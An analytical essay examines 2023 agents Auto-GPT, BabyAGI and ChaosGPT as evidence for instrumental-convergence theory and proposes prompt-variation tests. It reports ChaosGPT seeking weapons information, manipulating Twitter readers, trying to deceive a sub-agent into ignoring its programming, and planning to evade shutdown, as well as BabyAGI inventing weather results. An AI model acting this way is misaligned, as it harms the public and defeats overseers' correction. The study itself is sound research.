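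The word "your" in the sample role was also ambiguous. On the set-up screen, "your net worth" meant the user's. But the scaffold copied the role into a prompt addressed to the model, where "your" otherwise referred to the agent, as in "events from your past". Taken literally, the role was then an instruction for the agent to increase its own net worth. It is unclear whether any model read it that way, but if an agent planned to build up its own funds, this wording could have been the reason.

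The developers soon dropped the emphasis on wealth. In a later README, which came with a demo video dated 16 April, they wrote that Auto-GPT would "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set". The log that Corin posted on 23 April still showed the old examples on the set-up screen.

The developers warned in the early README that the program might not perform well in "complex, real-world business scenarios" and added, "if it actually does, please share your results!"

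### The developers' appeal for money

Near the top of the early README, the developers asked readers who could "spare a coffee" to help with API costs, the fees OpenAI charged for letting other programs send text to its models. A full day of development could easily cost as much as 20 dollars, they wrote, which was "quite limiting" for a free project. Sponsors could have their picture or company logo on the page.

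This was an ordinary request from people with bills to pay. The donations would have bought model calls, and so computing power, but no agent helped ask for them. The money in HustleGPT also came from people. According to Windows Central's *ChatGPT tried to run a business... it failed*, HustleGPT attracted up to 7,700 dollars in donations and investment.

At the bottom of the README, the developers invited readers to "join the conversation with the AI itself" by following a Twitter account called @En_GPT, short for Entrepreneur-GPT. There was no single AI to talk to, because each user ran a separate copy of the program with its own goals, and the model retained nothing between cycles. The developers also did not state in the README how much of the account's output a person selected or wrote. A hurried reader could easily have thought that an AI wanted donations, since the same page had a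 funding appeal at the top.

### What a run cost

OpenAI charged by the token. According to Tom's Guide's *Auto-GPT is a new AI that does the work for you*, GPT-4 cost 3 cents per 1,000 tokens of prompt and 6 cents per 1,000 tokens of output, while GPT-3.5 cost 0.2 cents per 1,000 tokens. The scaffold had to resend the standard instructions in every cycle, so the user paid for them each time.

A widely repeated estimate put the cost of a small task at 14.40 dollars. It appears in a blog post of 13 April by Xiao (2023), in *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, published by Jina AI, a company that sells software to AI developers. He assumed that each step filled GPT-4's window of 8,000 tokens, with 80 per cent going to the prompt and 20 per cent to the reply:

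- Prompt: 6,400 tokens at 3 cents per 1,000 = 19.2 cents
- Reply: 1,600 tokens at 6 cents per 1,000 = 9.6 cents
- One step: 28.8 cents
- Fifty steps: 14.40 dollars

The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions inflate the figure. A 1,600-token reply would be about 1,200 words long. Xiao's sample reply in the same post, from an agent called VueGPT that was meant to build a website, has just over a hundred words. It might come to 250 tokens with field names, brackets and a spoken summary.

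The prompt was probably smaller too, because the default limit in the surviving code left 3,000 tokens for the prompt and 1,000 for the reply. That code also chose commands with GPT-3.5 by default, while Xiao assumed GPT-4 throughout. Changing these assumptions one at a time makes a large difference:

| Model | Prompt tokens | Reply tokens | Cost per step | Cost of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
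| GPT-4, Xiao's assumptions | 6,400 | 1,600 | 28.8 cents | 14.40 dollars |
| GPT-4, 4,000-token limit | 3,000 | 1,000 | 15 cents | 7.50 dollars |
| GPT-4, shorter reply | 3,000 | 250 | 10.5 cents | 5.25 dollars |
| GPT-3.5, shorter reply | 3,000 | 250 | 0.65 cents | 33 cents |

The last three rows leave out extra calls, such as those to summarise web pages or consult sub-agents, so a real run would have cost somewhat more. The number of steps is even less certain. Xiao wrote that an average of 50 steps for a small task was "not uncommon", but he gave no data, and a run that got stuck could continue as long as its user allowed.

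The developers' own figure of 20 dollars for a full day of development is hard to reconcile with 28.8 cents a step. At that price, 20 dollars would have paid for 69 steps, or less than one and a half of Xiao's small tasks. Their steps probably cost less, unless they spent most of the day writing code and rarely ran the program.

One actual bill was far smaller, at about 45 cents. For New Atlas' *The insane promise*, a reporter asked an agent to find easy campfire songs and compile their lyrics and chords. It picked five songs, swapped one for another without mentioning it, and saved the results in three text files. Then it started over and spent ten or more steps browsing music websites without adding anything. The reporter stopped it after 94 requests.

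That works out at just under half a cent per request, so most of the requests almost certainly went to GPT-3.5, although the reporter described the program as running mostly on GPT-4. At GPT-4's prices, half a cent would buy a prompt of about 160 tokens, and Auto-GPT's standard instructions alone were several times longer. At GPT-3.5's price, it would buy about 2,400 tokens, which is a plausible size. Tom's Hardware's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI Are AI's New Hotness, But They Suck Right Now* similarly put the cost of a request at perhaps "only part of a penny".

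New Atlas also mentioned the $14.40 figure, which it credited to a website called AutoGPT.net. The prices, the 8,000 tokens and the 50 steps are the same as Xiao's, so this is almost certainly his estimate repeated. The article did specify that the figure was for "big, complex prompts".

Long loops on GPT-4 were a more serious expense. According to Xiao, several Twitter users reported that Auto-GPT was still stuck after running all night, and a GPT-4 call took about ten seconds. At that rate, an eight-hour run could make 2,880 calls, which would cost about 300 dollars at 10.5 cents each, though time spent loading web pages would reduce the number. The README sensibly advised users to set a spending limit with OpenAI.

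### "Every command has a cost"

The standard prompt, as copied in *AutoGPT's Prompt*, included the rule "Every command has a cost, so be smart and efficient". This required the model to be thrifty, but not to earn enough to cover its expenses or to find money for the next step.

The model had little information to use even for saving money. Neither this copy of the prompt nor the one in *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt* included prices, a budget or the amount spent so far. The model also couldn't reliably count its steps, because the scaffold left out older messages when space ran short. Choosing do_nothing saved almost no money, since the user still paid for the model call that chose it. Only task_complete reliably cut the bill, and the song agent could have used it after saving its five songs.

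A better planner might instead have concluded from the rule that an agent with more money can do more, since every command costs money. Omohundro's chess robot reasons similarly when it looks for money to buy books. But if an Auto-GPT agent had asked for funds for this reason, the request would have been weaker evidence than it looked, because the prompt had already mentioned cost. Researchers would have to delete that sentence from the prompt and see whether the agent still asked.

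### What the money-making agents achieved

Amjad Masad, the head of the programming company Replit, proposed that the "ultimate test for an LLM [large language model] agent is to make money". Zvi, who quoted him in April 2023, added that the agent would have to make a profit on its own and in a way that could grow. He asked how far such an agent would then be from reinvesting its gains and seeking more resources and power, and how much direction it had needed at the start.

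No agent from that spring is known to have passed this test. In the forum thread *Welcome to AutoGPT Discussions!*, a user reported trying several ways to make money with Auto-GPT. In the latest attempt, the user asked the agent to write an automated trading script. The agent gathered information, created a trading algorithm and tested it on past prices. The user thought this worked very well, but the program always crashed before it finished. The user's other large projects ended in bugs or loops.

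The user still believed that Auto-GPT could develop a really good algorithm. The post contains no log or trading results to support this, and strategies that do well on past prices often lose money on future ones.

Other attempts made less progress. Corin's Finance-GPT never bought a share. The New Atlas reporter tried Auto-GPT as a social media manager, a job close to the sample goal "Grow Twitter Account". After 20 steps, the agent had produced one text file with a bland strategy, and then got stuck in a loop of Google searches.

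New Atlas also reported that on 26 April the developer David Steen announced that his agent, CryptonautGPT, had exchanged one cryptocurrency for another. This showed that an agent could handle money if someone connected it to the necessary software. But Steen had taught it to sign transactions, and the exchange didn't show that it could make a profit.

Joshua Browder, chief executive of DoNotPay, a company that helps customers cancel subscriptions and dispute charges, claimed the most success. On 29 April he wrote on Twitter that he had given AutoGPT access to his bank, financial statements, credit report and email, and was so far $217.85 better off. According to The Decoder's *How GPT-4 and Auto-GPT could save you money*, his only instruction was to "find me money".

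| Source of the money | Amount | What happened, by Browder's account |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary subscriptions | About 81 dollars | The system found them and offered to cancel them |
| In-flight Wi-Fi | 36.99 dollars | The system asked whether it had worked, then drafted a letter; a bot sent it, and the airline refunded the charge |
| Comcast, his internet provider | 100 dollars | The system turned down an offer of 50 dollars and demanded 100 |

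These were savings, a refund and a credit, not income from a business. Browder also got 20 per cent off his Comcast bill for three months, and about a dozen other disputes were still open. The reports do not include the cost of the model calls, so his net gain is unknown.

Browder had a commercial reason to publicise the result, because he was building the system into a chat product for DoNotPay. It is also hard to tell how much Auto-GPT contributed, because DoNotPay already had tools for cancelling subscriptions and filing disputes. The New Atlas reporter suspected that these tools accounted for most of the result. Outsiders can't check this without the prompts and the log.

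The Comcast chat is still interesting because a model apparently asked a company for money and held out for more. Browder said that GPT-3 had never pushed back as hard. If true, this suggests that a better model could be a tougher negotiator. A commenter on Zvi's post wrote that an agent that notices "free dollar bills lying around" would be only a little alarming, but one that could profit by changing how people behave would be a much clearer warning. Cancelling forgotten subscriptions is like picking up dollar bills. Bargaining with customer service is a small step towards influencing people, but Browder had asked for the money and the agent was collecting it for him.

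### Did any agent ask for resources of its own?

Corin's Finance-GPT is the nearest thing to a test, because its plan included the step "Execute trades", which required a brokerage account, a password and money to invest. No command supplied these or let the agent ask for them, but it could have put a request in its thoughts or in the summary for the user, and Corin was reading along and typing replies. In the part of the log that he published, the agent repeated its plan and chose do_nothing, without asking for account access or funds.

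This was only one short run, probably with a weak model. An agent that fails to notice an obstacle can't seek the means to remove it, so the run is little evidence of what a more capable agent would do. But it shows that an agent could be far from meeting the theory's conditions even when its task involved money.

Browder gave his agent access to financial accounts at the start. The agent asked him for a fact it needed, whether the Wi-Fi had worked. ChaosGPT wrote about gaining power and resources, but its user had already made global dominance one of its goals.

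The known logs also contain no requests for computing power, possibly because the agents had no need to ask for it. The models ran on OpenAI's computers, which the scaffold accessed with the user's key. Whenever an agent chose another command, the scaffold made another model call at the user's expense. The song agent used more computing power than it needed when it started over, but most likely because it failed to recognise that it had finished, not because it was seeking more.

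The absence of logged requests is only weak evidence that the agents made none. Most users never published their logs, and Zvi noticed at the time how few people were sharing results of any kind. But an agent asking for money or a faster computer would have made a popular post in April 2023, so users had good reason to save the log.

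## BabyAGI's three prompts and its paperclip run

BabyAGI is easier to interpret than Auto-GPT because its original version could only produce text. It kept a list of tasks and had a language model write about them one at a time, so anything that looked like ambition had to come from the user's goal, three short prompts or the model itself.

### A to-do list in a loop

Nakajima modeled BabyAGI on his own working day. He told Fast Company Middle East, in *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI*, that he starts each morning with the first task on his list, adds tasks during the day, and reviews and reorders the list at night. BabyAGI followed the same routine using three prompts. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*, which explains how to rebuild the program with the LangChain toolkit, gives a full set of them.

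| Prompt | What the model receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | The goal, one task and the names of up to five finished tasks | Perform the task |
| Task creation | The goal, the task just finished, its result and the unfinished tasks | Create new tasks that do not overlap with the unfinished ones |
| Prioritisation | The goal and the unfinished tasks | Tidy and reorder the list; "Do not remove any tasks" |

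In outline, LangChain's version works like this, with MODEL standing for a call to the language model:

```
list = [first task]
repeat forever:
    task   = take the first task off the list
    past   = names of 5 finished tasks whose results best match the goal
    result = MODEL(perform the task; goal, past, task)
    save result under the task's name
    new    = MODEL(create new tasks; goal, task, result, list)
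    add new to the end of the list
    list   = MODEL(reorder the tasks; goal, list)
```

The prompts describe the model as a "task creation AI" or a "task prioritization AI" and mention the goal of "your team". The team was one model that the program called three times per round.

Like Auto-GPT, the program saved its results and searched them by similarity. But in LangChain's version, the search returned only the names of finished tasks. When the model wrote a report, its prompt would list the task of looking up the temperature without including the temperature itself. Nakajima's own code may have differed. He recalled on The Cognitive Revolution that it looked up similar earlier tasks when creating new ones, which at least initially kept it from repeating itself.

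No step checked whether the agent had reached its goal. LangChain added an optional limit on the number of rounds and noted in the code that without one the agent would "keep on going forever". Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that accidentally running up a large OpenAI bill was the most immediate risk of such agents.

### Doing a task by writing about it

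LangChain's guide described BabyAGI as an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks". In the guide's example, the goal was to write that day's weather report for San Francisco, and the first task was to make a to-do list. The model listed four steps, from checking the temperature range to publishing the report.

In the second round, it wrote that it had gathered data and that temperatures would range from 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. In the third, it claimed to be checking current conditions and put the day's range at 60 to 70 degrees. It had no access to weather data, so it made up both forecasts. The two probably differ because the third prompt didn't include the result of the second round.

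Sometimes the model only described what it was going to do. In LangChain's *BabyAGI*, a guide for JavaScript programmers, the model answered a task about the current temperature by writing that it would use an online weather service. The program treated this as a result and moved on to the next task, for which the model invented a UV index of 5 and added advice about sunscreen.

An earlier LangChain notebook has a grander goal, "Interstellar Travel", with "brush my teeth" as the first task. The model wrote that brushing teeth did not serve the goal. The second prompt then produced six tasks about spaceflight, starting with the cost of building a spacecraft. The model described how it would investigate the cost but gave no figure, and the program moved on to the design of a navigation system.

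### Why the list kept growing

Each round takes one task off the list, and then the second prompt tells the model to create new ones. The prompt doesn't offer the option of replying that nothing more is needed. The list gets longer whenever the model adds more than one task and the reordering step keeps them all.

| LangChain's run | Tasks on the list at the start of each round |
|---|---|
| Weather report, first guide | 1, 5, 9 |
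| Interstellar travel | 1, 6, 11 |
| Weather report, JavaScript guide | 1, 11, 11 |
| Short weather report, with web search | 1, 8, 12, 12, 12, 11, 10, 9, 8, 6 |

The first three runs ended after three rounds only because LangChain had set that limit. In the JavaScript run without web search, "Write a weather report for SF today" was last on the list both times, behind tasks such as checking the forecast for the next three months and, later, the dew point.

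The run with web search shows the problem best. In the first round, the model ignored the instruction to make a to-do list and wrote that San Francisco was sunny, at 70 degrees, with light winds and low humidity. The user had asked only for a short weather report, so this met the request. But the program had no way to recognise that, and the second prompt produced eight more tasks, including making graphs of the past week's weather.

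The agent continued for nine more rounds. It twice looked up the average wind speed over the past month, and got 3.2 metres per second, then 2.7. The task-creation prompt listed only unfinished tasks, so the agent could easily add a finished one again. It also reported making two graphs, although its only tools were a search engine and a to-do list writer.

The list probably stopped growing at twelve tasks because the model had reached the maximum length of a reply. At that length, the last entry broke off mid-sentence three times in a row. The list later got shorter, but this doesn't mean that the agent was nearly finished. At least one unfinished task disappeared before the last round, despite an instruction in the prompt not to remove any.

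Other developers' agents similarly strayed from their tasks. Sully Omar, a developer in Vancouver, told Fast Company Middle East that his agent was supposed to research the market for waterproof shoes but became distracted by shoelaces.

The prompt called for more tasks after every result, so a growing list doesn't by itself show growing ambition. When the goal was a voyage to the stars, the list soon included "managing resources" and finding renewable energy, but those resources were for the spacecraft. A task would count as resource-seeking by the agent only if it were about something the agent itself could use, such as more model calls or access to an account.

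Narrower requests produced more modest results. By the time of the podcast, Nakajima was using a version with web search to prepare for calls with large companies. He asked it to find a company's business units and suggest three uses of language models for each. A company with seven units yielded 21 ideas, and he ignored the bad ones.

### A company, a better world and paperclips

On The Cognitive Revolution, Nakajima described three early runs with open-ended goals. In the first, he asked the agent to build a mobile health company. It worked through a business model, a fundraising strategy, a hiring strategy and research on competitors. Fundraising and hiring are ways to get money and helpers, but they are also standard parts of a business plan, so the user's goal is enough to explain them. The agent only wrote about them and sent no job offers or requests for investment.

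Nakajima says his video of this run quickly reached a million impressions, and that viewers asked whether the agent could do anything besides start companies. He says he told it to make the world a better place, and it began listing ways to do so. He thinks the next goal was to build as many paperclips as possible.

That goal comes from a thought experiment Bostrom published in 2003. He imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. It uses everything for this, including what people need to live, though it has no hostility toward them. The example is often attributed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who helped make it famous and has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone.

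Nakajima recalled that his agent "started by saying this is actually kind of dangerous" and that its first step was to create safety protocols rather than look for steel. Someone brought the run to Yudkowsky's attention on Twitter. According to Nakajima, Yudkowsky retweeted the project and pointed out that the agent had begun with safety protocols, which was better than most big AI companies had done. If Nakajima remembered the remark correctly, it was more a criticism of the companies than praise for the agent. Nakajima then received conflicting private messages from people who feared an AI catastrophe and people who wanted AI to advance as fast as possible.

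His uncertain recollection that the agent came before GPT-4 is probably wrong. Nakajima's own write-up of the agent, which a reader of Zvi's post on Auto-GPT linked to, has GPT-4 in its title. So the paperclip run probably used that model, although a later version of the public code used GPT-3.5 by default. The podcast account covers only the start of the run. Nakajima didn't describe the protocols or say whether the agent ever started working on paperclips.

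### Two readings of the paperclip run

The run could count as evidence against the theory, because the agent had the textbook goal and its first step was a precaution rather than an attempt to acquire resources. On this reading, the model inferred that someone who asks for a lot of paperclips does not want them regardless of the consequences.

Readers of Zvi's post ran an informal test of that kind of understanding. They asked whether an AI assistant told to end cancer had satisfied the request if it did so by killing all life on Earth. One reader asked GPT-3 four times and counted two of the answers as a technical yes. Another asked GPT-4 four times. Most of its answers said the assistant had technically succeeded, but all of them condemned the result or said that it was not what the user had meant. When the reader asked GPT-4 to shorten each answer to yes or no, it answered "no" every time.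 Eight answers don't prove much, but they suggest that GPT-4 could usually tell a literal reading from a sensible one.

The warning about danger may instead have come from GPT-4's training text, which almost certainly included the paperclip thought experiment and many discussions of it. In LangChain's version, the execution prompt begins "You are an AI". If Nakajima's was similar, the model received a text about an AI making as many paperclips as possible, and a warning was a natural continuation.

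The scenario also appears in the paper that a language model reportedly wrote to accompany Nakajima's agent. A reader comment under *AI 6 Agents of Change*, an April 2023 newsletter post, quotes a passage about the "paperclips AI apocalypse" from the paper. The passage is weak evidence of what information the model had during the run, because the paper probably came later and Nakajima may have suggested the topic.

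A simple way to compare the two readings would be to run the agent many times with different objects. If it also began with safety protocols when told to make as many coat hangers as possible, the fame of the paperclip story would explain less. If the agent had instead planned to seize the world's steel mills in the paperclip run, that would have been weak evidence for instrumental convergence, since the model could have taken that plan from the story too.

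The precaution also seems to have depended on how the user set the task. *PaperclipGPT 4*, a forum post, describes an ordinary chat in which GPT-4 was told that it was PaperclipGPT and that maximising paperclip production was "literally" its only goal. GPT-4 accepted this as its "sole purpose" and began to lay out a plan. The post admits to leading the model somewhat, and the chat had no scaffold, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the exchange makes it hard to treat the safety protocols as a fixed trait of GPT-4.

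The protocols may not have restrained the agent anyway. If Nakajima's program passed on finished tasks as LangChain's did, a later step would have received the words "create safety protocols" but not the protocols. One of Zvi's readers imagined a more capable agent failing in a similar way. Its log would be full of warnings that the user didn't want the world turned into paperclips, but the part of the program that checked progress towards the goal wouldn't use them.

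The agent in Nakajima's run could only write text, so neither the danger nor the safety measures were real. Because it had no way to get steel or money, its failure to get them doesn't refute instrumental convergence or show that the model would be safe with a bank account and a way to place orders.

It was also a single run, and people probably remember it because it was funny. According to another of Zvi's readers, "make paperclips" was the most common trial task among people testing Auto-GPT in the project's voice chat. Many agents must have received the same goal that spring, and one that just searched for the price of wire would have been too ordinary to tweet about.

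## The ChaosGPT run, step by step

Nakajima gave BabyAGI a paperclip goal, which was harmless despite its sinister reputation. The user behind ChaosGPT instead gave Auto-GPT five goals, the first of which was to destroy humanity. On 5 April 2023, a YouTube channel named after the agent posted a recording of the run. According to Know Your Meme's *ChaosGPT*, the video was titled "ChaosGPT: Empowering GPT with Internet and Memory to Destroy Humanity".

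The user never published a log, so the best record of the run is what journalists quoted from the video. The earliest report, by Jason Koebler for Vice, is dated 7 April, but the file names of its two screenshots indicate that they were taken on the morning of 6 April. Koebler probably wrote the article that day, so by "yesterday", when he said the video had gone up, he most likely meant 5 April.

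### The persona and the five goals

The recording opens with "Continuous mode: Enabled" and Auto-GPT's usual warning about that setting, Inquirer Technology reported. The setting lets the agent act without a person approving each action. The recording then shows the agent's name and its "AI description", which Outlook Business' *After ChatGPT, What Is ChaosGPT, The AI Threatening To Destroy Humanity?* quotes as "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". The goals appear next, and the user confirms them.

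The user only had to confirm the name and goals, so the program had probably loaded them from a settings file saved earlier. There may have been previous attempts that nobody filmed.

Many reports reduced the goals to short phrases, but on the screen each phrase came with a sentence about the AI's motives. Inquirer Technology and the opening post of *ChaosGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, give the same wording, so the text is fairly reliable.

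| Goal | What the explanatory sentence added | Closest idea in the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy humanity | The AI sees humanity as "a threat to its own survival" and to the planet | Self-preservation |
| Establish global dominance | The AI aims to "accumulate maximum power and resources" | Acquiring resources |
| Cause chaos and destruction | The AI "finds pleasure" in this, as amusement or experiment | None |
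| Control humanity through manipulation | The AI plans to control emotions through social media and brainwash "its followers" | Gaining influence |
| Attain immortality | The AI seeks "its continued existence, replication, and evolution" | Self-preservation, copying itself, self-improvement |

Omohundro argued that a robot with the goal of winning at chess would try to survive, acquire resources and copy itself without being told to. ChaosGPT's user asked for all three, so when the agent later wrote that it lacked resources or had to avoid being shut down, it was working from instructions. Those passages are very weak evidence for instrumental convergence.

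The AI described in ChaosGPT's instructions saw people as enemies and enjoyed their suffering, which makes it closer to a film villain than to anything in Bostrom's paper. It also differs from the paperclip maximiser, which, as Vice pointed out, would wipe out humanity only as a by-product.

### From a web search to a tweet

Futurism quotes ChaosGPT's first reply. In its "thoughts", the agent wrote, "I need to find the most destructive weapons available to humans". Its "reasoning" was that this information would help it plan for chaos, destruction and dominance, "and eventually immortality", but it did not explain how weapons would make it immortal.

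The plan was to search Google for "most destructive weapons", analyse the results and write an article on the topic, and then work the weapons into the agent's long-term planning. An article would not obviously help the agent destroy anything, and this step makes more sense as a habit of a model that people mostly ask for text. According to Futurism, the agent wrote in the "criticism" field that it would need other GPT systems to reach its goal. This idea probably came from Auto-GPT's standard prompt, which required a criticism and listed GPT-3.5 helpers among the agent's resources.

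The search led to a news article about the Tsar Bomba, the most powerful nuclear device ever detonated, which the Soviet Union tested in 1961. ChaosGPT recorded what it had found. The quoted output shows only a search for information, although Futurism described this stage as an attempt to "source nukes". No report describes the agent looking for a seller, a storage site or a way to build anything.

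It then decided to tweet about the bomb "to attract followers who are interested in destructive weapons". The first tweet went out at 9:21 a.m. on 5 April. It named the Tsar Bomba and included the question, "what would happen if I got my hands on one?"

Fifteen minutes later, a second tweet described human beings as "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence" and called for their elimination before they did more harm to the planet. According to The Decoder, the agent reasoned that it would need more power before it could have a weapon like the Tsar Bomba, and that the most sensible way to get power was to manipulate people, within the law, starting on Twitter. It expected that accusing humanity of destroying the planet would stir readers' emotions and make it easier to win them over to its "violent plans".

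Much of this came from the prompt. The user's first goal described humanity as a threat to the planet, and the fourth named social media as a means of control. The concern for the law matches Auto-GPT's standard instruction to every agent to pursue strategies "with no legal complications". ChaosGPT combined these into an argument that getting a weapon requires power, which in turn requires an audience.

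### The helper that refused

Later in the video, ChaosGPT started a sub-agent running on GPT-3.5 and asked it to research deadly weapons. The sub-agent replied that it was focused only on peace. According to Vice, ChaosGPT then devised a plan to deceive the sub-agent and told it to ignore its programming. The sub-agent still declined, and ChaosGPT went back to searching Google by itself.

The refusal probably deprived the agent of very little information. In the surviving Auto-GPT code, a sub-agent could not open web pages, so even if it had complied, it could only have repeated what GPT-3.5 had learned in training. The refusal also did little to restrain ChaosGPT, because the main agent could already search the web and did so in the next model call.

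The attempt to persuade the helper is more interesting because the model applied the character it was given to a situation the user hadn't mentioned. The user's goals were about manipulating humans, and none of them mentioned other AI systems. But the description called ChaosGPT "manipulative", and the scaffold had a command for sending a helper another message.

Reports disagree on when ChaosGPT tried to enlist other GPT agents. IFLScience places the attempt before the tweets and says the agent turned to humans only after it failed. It quotes ChaosGPT as reasoning that "Twitter has over 300 million active users" and would bring it influence and followers. If that account is right, turning to people would be a fairly resourceful response to a refusal.

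Koebler's order, with the plan to tweet before the helper, is more likely to be right because he wrote earlier and described only the first video. IFLScience covered the agent after the account had gained thousands of followers, and the article also drew on later events. If Koebler was right, ChaosGPT responded to the refusal by returning to a method it had already used.

### The second video and the ban

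Around 12 April, the channel posted another video. Dupré, in *AI Tasked With Destroying Humanity Now Trying New Tactic*, quotes its main passage, in which ChaosGPT decides to "prioritize the goals that are more achievable" and goes through the user's list:

- Destroying humanity might require more power and resources, "which I currently do not have".
- Global dominance would also take a lot of resources and might fail because of unforeseen challenges.
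- Chaos and destruction might be easy to cause but would not bring it closer to its end goal.
- Control through manipulation was possible with its present resources and might help with its "ultimate objective".

Here ChaosGPT cited power and resources as reasons to put two goals aside. It did not ask for money, computing power or access to anything, which fits Bostrom's caveat about agents with no easy way to acquire resources. It did choose to pursue influence, but the user had made influence a goal.

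Under its new plan, ChaosGPT would analyse the comments on its earlier tweets, reply in ways that promoted its cause, research manipulation techniques, and use social media to win people over. In its self-criticism, it wrote that manipulating emotions could backfire and that its methods should be legal "to avoid legal complications". The phrase "legal complications" again matches the standard prompt. It also wrote that it should stay hidden from authorities "who might try to shut me down before I can achieve my objectives".

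That last remark comes very close to Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, because the agent treats being switched off as a problem for its other goals. But the user had asked for immortality and described humanity as a threat to the AI's survival, which gave the model two simpler reasons to mention shutdown. The remark would have been startling if the user had asked for something unrelated, such as recipes.

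The account may have started replying to commenters before the video went up. In tweets from 9 April, preserved by Know Your Meme, it answered several people by name. It told one that its programming was "flawless", promised another a reward "under our rule", and told a third that humanity was doomed. These replies fit the first half of the four-step plan, so the filmed session may date from 9 April or earlier.

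The tweets were poor manipulation because they insulted the people they were supposed to persuade and openly announced the scheme. The account even encouraged an opponent. When asked a question apparently about a rival project called CounterChaosGPT, it replied that keeping the rival running was important and asked for any useful details, Outlook Business reported. The plan's third step was to research manipulation techniques, but no report describes that research.

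Twitter later banned the account, according to a poster in *ChaosGPT*, who was surprised because they thought it was obviously a joke. The date of the ban is unclear. Electronic Specifier's *ChaosGPT* also reports the suspension and notes that the YouTube channel remained online with two videos.

### What the user, the scaffold and the model each contributed

The table below lists the run's actions one by one. The middle column is based on surviving copies of Auto-GPT's prompt and code from that spring. The user had modified the program, so some details may have been different.

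| Action | What the user had written | What the scaffold offered | What the model chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for weapons | Destroy humanity | A web search command | To start with weapons, and the search terms |
| Note on the Tsar Bomba | Nothing about any particular weapon | File commands and an instruction to save important information | To record the most powerful bomb it found |
| First tweet | Control people through social media; "followers" | Perhaps a command for tweeting | To aim at people interested in weapons |
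| Second tweet | Humanity threatens the planet | The same, plus advice to avoid legal trouble | To turn the accusation into an emotional appeal |
| Request to the helper | Nothing about helpers | Commands for opening and messaging sub-agents | To hand over the weapons research |
| Attempt to talk the helper round | "Manipulative" | A command for sending another message | To deceive another model |
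| Return to searching | Continuous mode, so the run went on | A web search command | To drop the helper and do the work itself |
| New plan in the second video | All five goals | Required fields for a plan and self-criticism | To rank the goals and use one as a means to others |
| Replies to commenters | Win over followers | Unclear | Promises to supporters and threats to critics |

The last column shows some real planning. The user only listed five goals, and the model treated influence as achievable and useful for the larger ones. The user had mentioned followers, but the model picked a first audience and linked it to the weapons search. It also stopped prompting the helper after two refusals. Corin's Finance-GPT handled an obstacle worse, repeatedly trying to download the same Forbes article.

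None of this required unusual ability. GPT-4 also wrote a seven-step plan for a short story about flowers, and searching Google again after a failed request is about the simplest alternative on the list of commands. The model looked for the most destructive weapon, but tweeting was its only means of acting on what it found, and it never connected its plans to anything that could cause physical harm.

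### What nobody outside could check

Someone staged much of the episode for viewers by writing the agent's villain role, turning on continuous mode, recording the screen and posting the result. A person also almost certainly opened the Twitter account, because none of Auto-GPT's known commands did that. IFLScience's description of the agent "joining Twitter" therefore overstates what the agent did.

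That person remains unknown. Electronic Specifier attributes the project to an enthusiast who wanted to explore the problems of AI and make the public more aware of them. This motive is plausible but hard to confirm, because the videos name no author. A wish to entertain people or attract viewers would explain the videos equally well.

It is also uncertain how the tweets reached Twitter. Some versions of Auto-GPT had a send_tweet command, but the list of tools that Futurism quotes for ChaosGPT covers only web browsing, files, other GPT agents and running code. The user may have added a Twitter command, left it out of the list, or copied the model's text into Twitter by hand. To reply to people by name on 9 April, the agent also needed some way to read their comments, and a person could have chosen which ones it saw.

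Continuous mode only removed the approval step, and the agent stopped whenever its program did. Dupré wrote instead that the mode kept the agent going until it reached its goal, so it was "still kicking" by the second video. A poster in the forum thread asked, "Who's to say ChaosGPT is even running?" and pointed out that everything would end when the user's laptop was off. The videos show two sessions, and a working Twitter account between them doesn't prove that the program ran the whole time.

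It seems unlikely that the user invented the whole run, if only because faking it would have been more work than doing it. Auto-GPT was free, and a model given these instructions would easily produce such text. The quoted replies also have the fields that the program required, and they repeat phrases from its standard prompt that a forger would have had little reason to include. It is less certain that the agent wrote the tweets, since the user could have written or edited any of them. The user could also have tried several runs and published only the most entertaining parts.

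Reports also conflict on which model produced the text. The Decoder says ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5. A poster in the forum thread thought it was mostly GPT-4, with GPT-3.5 for the sub-agents. Outlook Business and IFLScience mention GPT-4 only when describing Auto-GPT generally, and IFLScience's phrase "driven by GPT-4" comes from Auto-GPT's README. The README's description was unreliable, because the surviving code chose commands with GPT-3.5 by default. GPT-3.5 is therefore somewhat more likely, though Vice identified only the helper agent as GPT-3.5, and The Decoder could have applied that detail to the whole run.

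The answer affects how to interpret the refusal. If GPT-3.5 was both the main agent and the sub-agent, the same model produced a plan to destroy humanity in one chat and a statement supporting peace in another, so the difference must have come largely from the text it received. The main agent had a persona, five goals and a format to fill in, while a sub-agent in the standard program received little more than a name and a request. If GPT-4 was the main agent, differences between the two models could also explain the contrast.

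### What it did in the world

When Koebler wrote his report, ChaosGPT's only effect outside the user's computer was two tweets from an account with 19 followers. Press attention later brought the account thousands more. Dupré suspected that most had come to watch, and she saw far more derision than praise in the comments. The agent did not obtain weapons or money, gain access to anyone else's systems, or even persuade its own helper.

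The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* judged that ChaosGPT had neither the intelligence nor the means to operate dangerous weapons, and could at worst tweet about them. The newsletter was more concerned about individual bad actors. It argued that if someone one day builds an AI that can cause severe harm, it will take only one person to ask for that harm. A user told Auto-GPT to destroy humanity less than a week after its public release.

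## Instruction, role play or instrumental reasoning: arguments and tests

In its second video, ChaosGPT wrote that it lacked the power and resources to destroy humanity. A model can produce a sentence like that because it is obeying an instruction to seek power, because it is playing a character who would want power, or because it has worked out that power would help with its task. Only the third explanation would support Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments. A single transcript often fits all three, but each implies a different result when someone changes the prompt.

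### What each explanation predicts

Suppose an agent is labelling birdsong recordings for a nature reserve and partway through tries to get access to a bigger server. Suppose also that its prompt includes an order to obtain more computing power and describes the agent as power-hungry. Researchers could change one thing at a time and run the agent again.

| Change | If the agent was obeying | If it was playing a role | If it was reasoning about means |
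|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the order | It stops | It continues, because the character still wants power | It continues, because the server still helps |
| Delete the description | It continues | It stops, or tries much less often | It continues |
| Make the server useless for the job | It continues | It continues | It stops |
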